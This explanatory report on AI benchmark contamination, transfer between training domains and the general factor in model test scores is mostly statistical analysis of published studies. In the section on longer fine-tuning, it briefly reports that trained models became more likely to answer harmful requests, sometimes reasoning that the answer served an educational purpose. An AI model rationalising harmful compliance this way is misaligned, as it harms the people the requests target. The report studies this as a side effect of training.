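These results don't prove that the older models lacked only familiarity with the format, because fine-tuning on thousands of mathematics problems can also teach a model mathematics. The method is hard to apply to commercial models, which outsiders can't freely retrain, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6's six-point lead over Claude Fable 5 would remain if both had practised on the same number of matrix puzzles.

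Some formats also contain shortcuts. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) describes one in RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles. Each wrong option differed from the correct answer in a single attribute, such as size or colour. A program could therefore find the answer by picking the most common value of each attribute among the options, without using the matrix. A network trained on RAVEN could get excellent scores this way without learning to solve matrices. A revised version, I-RAVEN, removed the flaw.

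### Altered puzzles

The simplest way to alter a test is to change details that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) does this by turning GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when only the numbers changed.

Camposampiero and colleagues made larger changes to I-RAVEN. They present each panel as a list of numbers that stand for its attributes. In one of the original puzzles, the rows are:

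(3,5,5), (6,5,5), (4,5,5)
(4,3,1), (3,3,1), (6,3,1)
(6,1,7), (4,1,7), ?

The first number takes the values 3, 4 and 6 once each in every row, and the other two don't change within a row, so the answer is (3,1,7). I-RAVEN-X uses the same kinds of rules but has ten panels per row instead of three, and up to 1,000 possible values per attribute instead of 10. A model that had only learned common small patterns should do much worse on it.

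The researchers compared two earlier models, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4, with two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, here thousands of words per puzzle. The arithmetic columns cover attributes where one panel's value is the sum of the others in its row. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Whole puzzles, I-RAVEN | Whole puzzles, I-RAVEN-X | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN-X |
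| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 92.6 | 80.6 | 86.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 65.8 |

On average, arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3 to 4.4 percent for the earlier models and from 80.5 to 63.0 percent for the reasoning models. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise much better.

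The real difference is probably smaller. The reasoning models chose from eight options that combined two possible values for each attribute, so a guess at a value had a 50 percent chance of being right. The earlier models apparently had to produce the value themselves, so a guess would almost never succeed. If a reasoning model works out the value in a proportion k of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Solving for k turns the reasoning models' fall from 80.5 to 63.0 percent into a fall from 61 to 26 percent, compared with the earlier models' fall from 59 to 4. By this estimate, the reasoning models still did better, and with one prompt per puzzle instead of the earlier models' 21, but they also lost more than half of their arithmetic ability.

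Most of this does not show in the scores for whole puzzles. Only two of the three attributes can follow an arithmetic rule, each with a probability of 1/4. A model that masters every other rule and gets arithmetic right half the time has a 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8 chance of getting each of these two attributes right. It therefore solves (7/8)², or 77 percent, of the puzzles, which is almost exactly GPT-4's score.

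The researchers also gave the reasoning models puzzles with irrelevant or uncertain information. Adding ten irrelevant attributes to each panel reduced the whole-puzzle score of o3-mini, at medium effort, from 81.0 to 69.8 percent and that of DeepSeek R1 from 82.8 to 77.0 percent. Another version replaced each exact value with a set of probabilities for neighbouring values. With both changes, o3-mini scored 17.0 percent and DeepSeek R1 scored 23.2 percent, not far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

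This collapse is poor evidence of memorisation, because someone who understood the rules perfectly might also lose track of hundreds of numbers. On the basic version of I-RAVEN-X, longer rows and larger numbers didn't lower DeepSeek R1's score on whole puzzles, so it can't have relied mainly on remembered I-RAVEN answers.

### Results from 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) acknowledges that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have affected such results. To check for contamination, OpenAI used a second version based on vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the newer version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on the original and 11.5 percent on the newer one.

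The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop. Astra beat Sol on both versions, by 21.5 and 27.5 points, so the ranking of the two models looks much more trustworthy than the perfect score.

Developers have less opportunity to prepare for new test formats. When the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored even 1 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Astra's much higher scores were on a set that ARC Prize calls semi-private (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain them. But the format was public by then, and practice on similar games may have helped.

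Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, repeats simple questions and varies them slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 got every repeat and variant right (Techkoll, 2026, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test*). An error on a variant might mean that the model had practised only the usual version, while an error on an exact repeat is more likely to be a random slip. A perfect record is also very hard to achieve, since a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 attempts.

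### Models and coached test takers

A test score alone doesn't show whether a highly practised model or a coached person has learned the skill or only how to handle one kind of question. Rankings of models or people are also unfair if some prepared much more than others.

A model can practice much more than a person, though, because it can train on as many puzzles as a program can generate. People's gains level off after a few attempts, and even coaching rarely adds more than about 10 IQ points, so a coached person's score is still a rough guide to their ability. GPT-4o's 31-point difference between two supposedly similar tests suggests that a model's score can be off by much more.

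Unlike people, models don't normally learn from taking a test. A model's weights stay the same while it answers, so Tracking AI's seven runs are separate attempts by an unchanged model, unless the developer trains it on the questions between runs.

Researchers can also train two copies of the same model, one with matrix puzzles and one without, and compare them on other kinds of reasoning. They can't run this experiment on people.

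## Whether training an AI model on one kind of task improves others

Far transfer is rare in people. To look for it in language models, researchers train a model on, say, mathematics problems and see whether it gets better at programming, planning or reading. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which are much less capable than the leading commercial ones.

### The Transferability Index

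Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that did well at mathematics after extra training. They sorted benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as answering questions about a passage). For each benchmark, they calculated how much the extra training had changed the model's score:

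relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index (TI) compares the average gain in one of the other groups with the average gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 40 percent and its scores on other reasoning tasks rise by 10 percent, the index is 25. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks, which AI researchers call forgetting.

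On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine listed models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3 to −166, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. But seven of the nine supervised models started from a version that already followed instructions well. All six reinforcement learning models started from a version fresh from pretraining, which had less ability to lose and more room to improve.

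Huan and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison using Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its own final answer was correct. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
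| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
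| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became far better at mathematics, but only the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on everything else in the table. Its index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, compared with 68.6 and −41.2 for the fine-tuned copy.

The index of 79.6 depends heavily on one benchmark, ACPBench. The score there rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 percent, while the gains on the other three reasoning benchmarks were between 7 and 37 percent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3 for the same untrained model, perhaps because its set-up made it easier for the model to answer in the required form. With that starting score, the index would be about 14.

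The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics, so the raw scores are a better guide. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without long reasoning, improved by only 18 percent on average in mathematics and got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's writing more than reinforcement learning did. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned copy's response contained 158 words or word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the 158, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", belong in a long mathematical solution rather than an email.

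### Longer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may have seemed to transfer poorly partly because it stopped too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the solutions, they found the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting point. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3 and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9.

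Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent, and its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 44.1 to 53.0 percent. Training it instead on real mathematics problems with only a short summary of each solution raised the AIME score to just 17.0 percent. The model apparently learned from the long Countdown solutions to check its steps and abandon approaches that weren't working, which the summaries didn't show.

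This worked only for fairly strong models. Weaker ones wrote longer answers but improved little. The models also became more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve an educational purpose.

When a model learns from a stronger one, some of the apparent transfer between subjects may come from the teacher. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models got better at mathematics when a teacher model guided their answers to programming or science questions, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

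### Which subjects benefit

Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't need a teacher, so it gives a cleaner test of transfer between subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (June 2025) trained copies of two Qwen models, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain.

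Even in mathematics and code, the easier benchmarks gained most from training on other domains. Harder training problems had mixed effects. A model trained on mostly difficult mathematics scored 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 percent for a model trained on a mixture, but it scored lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming benchmark, with 73.1 percent compared with 82.3.

Transfer failed most clearly on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on all six domains, including such puzzles, scored 39.4 percent. Three models of the same size that other developers had trained on mathematics or on science and technical subjects scored 1 percent or less.

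In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 examples from one of four domains. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the change in test accuracy during training, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
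| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves logic puzzles improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved performance on the puzzles only a little.

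Some of these gains are probably not gains in reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 percent, which is still worse than guessing. It may have learned how to present an answer without learning any science.

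*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by using a benchmark on which the model already answered in the right format. Reinforcement learning on finding mathematical counterexamples raised the model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 83 to 88 percent. With fine-tuning alone, the score was 82 percent. This is better evidence that reasoning itself can transfer, though only from one kind of mathematics to another.

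### Order and forgetting

Yang and colleagues also trained the model on two domains in succession. Mathematics followed by science gave 83.3 percent in mathematics and 40.8 percent in science, slightly better than training on either subject alone. The reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4 percent. Training on mathematics second removed much of what the model had gained in science, and training on science first seems to have made mathematics harder to learn.

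With three domains, the worst training order was science, then mathematics, then logic. The model trained in that order scored 63.8 percent in logic, even though logic came last, compared with 88.1 percent for a model trained only on logic. Mixing all three domains from the start gave 95.4 percent in logic and 40.0 percent in science. The smaller differences may not mean much, because the logic-only model scored 97.7 percent in another measurement in the paper. Yang and colleagues have not tested an explanation for why order matters.

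Forgetting can be worse in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, cut a model's success rate in a simulated online shop by 56.4 percent. The loss was only 11.2 percent when the model had first been trained with supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can protect against forgetting as well as cause it.

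### The same problems, two models

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported using reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. In each of 200 steps, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and the training made correct answers more likely.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
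| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
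| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Qwen improved on eight of the study's 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. The difference may be partly because Gemma had already been through instruction training and learned much less mathematics from the problems, so it had less to transfer.

Differences between models can't fully explain these results, though. Huan and colleagues had trained the same Qwen model by the same method on nearly the same problems, and its HaluEval score rose by 5.0 points, whereas in this experiment it fell by 6.7. The IFEval score rose by 0.8 points in their experiment and fell by 6.6 in this one. The details of training and testing are evidently enough to turn a small gain into a loss.

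In some of the losses, the trained model got the form of the answer wrong. One ToolUse item called for a request for five facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made one correct request. The trained model made the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. Other losses are errors of judgement. In a HaluEval item, the trained model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines was older, although the original model had rejected it.

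Supervised fine-tuning did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. Both scored 0 on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions. Even a model that had forgotten every relevant fact could get some answers right by guessing, so the models probably no longer answered in the required form.

### Fewer strategies and more solved problems

Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each. Another language model sorted the attempts by strategy, so two programs with the same central idea counted as one strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies across its attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time.

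In 12.7 percent of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that problem. The original model may still have been able to use these strategies. A strategy it used 5 percent of the time would have a 44 percent chance (0.95¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

The researchers gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem to test whether a narrower range of strategies left some problems out of reach. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised success on a single attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share of problems solved at least once from 34 to 51 percent.

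On AIME 2024, the single-attempt success rate also rose, from 15.7 to 33.5 percent, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. The original model had solved one of those two problems only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

More solved problems don't require new strategies either. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

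1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.0001 probability of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the probability is 0.001, the chance is about 64 percent. Training that makes a very rare successful strategy ten times as common can therefore turn a problem that looked impossible into one the model usually solves within 1,024 attempts.

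### How reweighting strategies could cause transfer and forgetting

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their theory, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more common, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way.

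Let S be the set of strategies that training favours most for a new problem. At the end of training, the probability of each strategy z in S is

P_after(z) = P_before(z) / P_before(S)

and every other strategy has a probability of 0. The favoured strategies keep their proportions and share out the probability that the others have lost.

Suppose a model uses three strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training eliminates the third without changing the ratio between the other two. The first rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the second to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If only the second strategy solves a new task, the model's success rate on it rises from 0.3 to 0.375, which looks like transfer. If only the third strategy solves it, the success rate falls from 0.2 to 0, which looks like forgetting. The effect of the same training therefore depends on the new task and on the model's starting probabilities.

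Supervised fine-tuning is riskier in this theory because it favours only the strategies in the worked examples. If all the examples used the first strategy, its probability would rise to 1, and success on the task that needs the second strategy would fall from 0.3 to 0, even though the second strategy also works on the training problems.

The change is more gradual before training ends. Suppose training has quadrupled the odds of the second strategy against the third on a single training problem. Overlap measures how similarly the model represents two problems. If the new problem's overlap with the training problem is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise by a factor of 4^0.5 = 2, from 1.5 to 3. If the overlap is 0, the odds stay at 1.5.

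The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The model chooses from a fixed list of strategies and already has some chance of using each one.
- Training doesn't change how the model represents problems, and the representations of different training problems don't overlap.
- The model can learn to solve all the training problems, and training continues until its behaviour stops changing.
- The training includes a penalty for departing from the original model, but the penalty is vanishingly small.
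- Training doesn't affect how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. The success rates in the example also assume that the right strategy always works.

Real training violates several of these assumptions. It stops after a limited number of steps, so an unfavoured strategy becomes rare without disappearing. The first assumption rules out new strategies from the start, so the theory shows that reweighting could explain the results but doesn't establish that models never learn anything new.

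Some individual problems fit the theory well. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs was fast because it sorted the numbers first. A version trained on both mathematics and programming never solved it, because all of its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised the number of correct attempts from 0 to 74.

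Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, provide independent evidence that strategies matter. They built sets of problems that combined a topic (probability or combinatorics) with a method (finding a quantity that stays the same or counting the same collection in two ways). They fine-tuned five small models on 450 solutions from one set and tested them on another.

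A model preparing for probability problems solved using a constant quantity, for example, could train on combinatorics problems solved with the same method or on probability problems solved with the other method. Training on the same method gave results an average of 10.8 percentage points higher than training on the same topic. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Superficial resemblance can't explain the result, because problems on the same topic were more alike in wording. The experiments covered only mathematics. An AI model wrote the problems, and the researchers kept only those it naturally solved with the intended method.

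### How far this resembles human transfer

Goudarzi and colleagues' result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, if a solution method counts as an element. The poor transfer from mathematics to zebra puzzles also resembles what psychologists have found in studies of memory training.

Training a model on one task can make it forget how to do others, an effect less familiar in people. People who spend weeks on a memory task don't lose the ability to answer yes or no. A model uses the same weights for everything, and training on one task can change them without any check on how well it still does the others. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing tasks in training.

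The biggest difference is pretraining on broad text, which has no close human counterpart. Before these experiments begin, a language model has already processed far more mathematics, code and science than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yang and colleagues and Cheng, Hao and colleagues both suspect that this is why mathematics improves after almost any training, while logic puzzles, presumably rarer in the pretraining text, need to be practised directly. If so, much of the transfer to mathematics comes from making an existing ability easier to use. This resembles a person scoring higher on a retest because they now understand the instructions, rather than becoming more intelligent by practising a memory game.

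Nobody has tested this explanation properly. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) comes closest, with models that learned to write coherent mathematical solutions or programs without any pretraining on language. They failed to generalise between mathematics and programming, but so did the study's pretrained models. A better test would pretrain two models on the same text, but with the mathematics removed for one of them, then train both on knights and knaves puzzles. If pretraining is the explanation, only the model that had already seen mathematics should get much better at it.

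## Whether AI models' test scores share a general factor

Factor studies compare many finished models to see whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on others, whereas transfer experiments follow one model as it learns to see whether training in one subject improves its performance in another. The two can give different answers. For example, if every developer trained its models separately on mathematics, programming and science, and some developers trained more on all three, scores would correlate strongly even if no training carried over between subjects.

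Every large study so far has found mostly positive correlations between models' test scores. But researchers have reported anything from one general factor to eight separate skills, and the largest factor's share of the variance ranges from 33 to 90 percent. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in their calculations and in which models and tests they used.

### Three factors in 29 models

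*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to test whether AI models' scores share a general factor. The researchers took published results for 29 early models, such as versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

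There could still be a general factor, because the three factors correlate with one another. The correlation is 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. If a single general factor explains these correlations, each should equal the product of the two factors' loadings on it. The loading for comprehension is then √(0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22), or almost 1, and the loadings for reasoning and language modelling are 0.51 and 0.43. On these figures, comprehension would be practically the same as the general factor. The estimate is rough, since the true value of the lowest correlation could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53.

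The language modelling factor comes mainly from four tasks that test how well a model predicts ordinary text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be worse at these tasks and better at reasoning. Later studies mostly left out text-prediction tasks, so they were unlikely to find this factor.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average and account for 78 percent of the variance in reasoning scores. No other model scored much more than 1 standard deviation above the average. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few AI models. A second statistical method gave largely the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models.

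### From 85 percent to 66

People who discuss a general factor in AI often say it explains 85 percent of the variance in test scores. The figure comes from a preprint, Ilić (2023), *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. It analysed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly small, freely available models. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, which almost automatically produces a figure of about 85 percent.

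Nineteen of the 22 tests were subjects from a single benchmark, MMLU, and had the same multiple-choice format. Ilić also drew pairs of random ten-test batteries and found that their general factors correlated at 0.99. Johnson and colleagues got a similar result for people using three batteries that different teams had designed independently, whereas nearly all the tests in Ilić's batteries came from MMLU.

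Ilić and Gignac improved on this in 2024. They started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests they used had an average correlation of 0.73, with a range from 0.35 to 0.99.

They had planned to fit a general factor above four broad abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model failed because it gave negative variances for two of the four abilities, and a variance can't be negative. Models with only one or two factors fitted poorly. The version they accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests, a second factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. It fits well, but they had adjusted it to the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been for the original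 model.

In that version, the general factor accounts for 66 percent of the variance. The formula for the first principal component gives a higher figure for 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73:

(1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 = 75 percent

Switching to strict factor analysis would alone lower the figure to about 73 percent. The rest of the difference arises because the accepted model assigns some of the shared variance to the second factor and the three extra links. This leaves an average squared loading of 0.656 on the general factor.

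Even 66 percent is well above the 40 to 50 percent usual in people. Part of the gap comes from random measurement error, which lowers correlations. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by their reliability corrects for this. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, compared with a median of 0.97 for their model tests, many of which have hundreds of questions. The correction raises the average correlation from about 0.48 to 0.61 in people and from 0.73 to 0.75 in models, which cuts the gap by almost half.

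The tests were also less varied than those in a good human test battery. None measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. More varied tests would probably have lowered the average correlation.

A later analysis of the same leaderboard, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), also found a single general factor, but it didn't explain all the correlations between tests. For example, models that did unusually well on GPQA for their general level also tended to do unusually well on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that, like GPQA, requires specialist knowledge. In human test scores, broad abilities also appear as correlations that the general factor doesn't explain.

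### Standard benchmarks and basic cognitive tests

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed results for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They compared their data with random data to decide how many factors to keep, and kept only one. That factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

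They suspected that such benchmarks all measure much the same thing and miss more basic abilities, so they adapted three psychological tests for models and called the collection NeuroCognition. The first is Raven's matrices. In the second, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it already has reason to rule out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule it must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

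Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took these tests. Their average score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their score on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09. In people, Raven's matrices have a fairly high loading on the general factor, so a true correlation near zero would be an important difference between people and models.

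Ten models aren't enough to establish that. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and for 0.86 it runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The matrix score correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had results on both. The pictures also came from the RAVEN collection, whose answer options contain the shortcut described earlier. Some models may have been bad at reading the pictures, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was with the pictures of balanced scales. If so, the correlation with text benchmarks could rise as vision improves.

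### Why the percentages differ

Two more studies show how much the answer depends on the method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and film recommendations. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they call skills.

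The average correlation between tests makes some of the studies easier to compare. A plain average of the test scores captures the share of variance given by the formula, and the first component captures at least that much, whatever the pattern of correlations.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Reported share of largest factor | Minimum share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
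| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% | 58% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variance | 66% |

The reported shares range from 33 to 85 percent, but the minimum shares range only from 58 to 85 percent. The study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors, therefore has a first component at least as strong as the one usually found in people. They reported 33 percent because they rotated their factors. Rotation divides the shared variance among several factors so that each corresponds to a recognisable group of tests, and it doesn't change how well the factors together fit the data.

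The 72 percent that Kearns reports has a different denominator, the variance that the tests have in common, which is less than their total variance.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Kearns repeated the analysis on the same models and tests after correcting for guessing and stretching both ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. The largest factor's share fell from 72 to 41 percent, and a second factor had 37 percent. There may still be a general factor above these two, but someone who looked only at the largest factor's share would draw opposite conclusions from the two analyses.

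The number of factors found depends on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that each explained more variance than a single test, and also required that the factors together explain 85 percent of the variance. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, chance would produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4, so this rule can easily keep factors that reflect only noise. Maimon and colleagues report that their factors stayed stable when they changed the tasks and models, which is some evidence that the factors are not just noise. But their method treats the skills as uncorrelated, so it could not have revealed a general factor that the skills share.

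### Which models are in the sample

Finding a representative sample of models is difficult in factor studies too. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly.

Mixing old and new models strengthens the general factor. Suppose that among models of one generation, two tests each have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.50. If an equally large second generation has the same spread and correlation but scores 20 points higher on both tests, pooling the two generations doubles each test's variance from 100 to 200 and raises the covariance from 50 to 150, so the correlation becomes 150/200 = 0.75. With 12 such tests, the first principal component's share of the variance rises from 54 to 77 percent, although the correlation within each generation is still 0.50.

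Near-duplicates can distort the result even more. Adding 100 almost identical copies of one model to 100 independent models from the first generation raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.83 if the copied model scores 20 points above the independent models' average on both tests. If it scores 20 points above average on one test and 20 below on the other, the correlation falls to −0.50. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average correlation was 0.84 among all 1,232 models and 0.73 among the 591 that remained after Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates. The near-duplicates may be one reason for the difference, but the two analyses also used different tests.

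None of this fully accounts for the positive correlations, which appear in early and recent models, in small and large samples, in samples with duplicate models and samples mostly free of them, and on tests from several sources. AI models' test scores do share a general factor in the statistical sense, at least on text-based tests and in samples that include models of quite different quality. The exact percentage of variance it explains means little without a description of the sample and method.

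### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since, as developers moved from relying on larger models to reasoning models, tools and specialised training. The study covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Most of the scores came from developers' own reports, and only 42 percent of the possible scores were available.

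Among the nineteen models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance in their scores. Some of that is because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, the share fell to 77 percent, which is still high.

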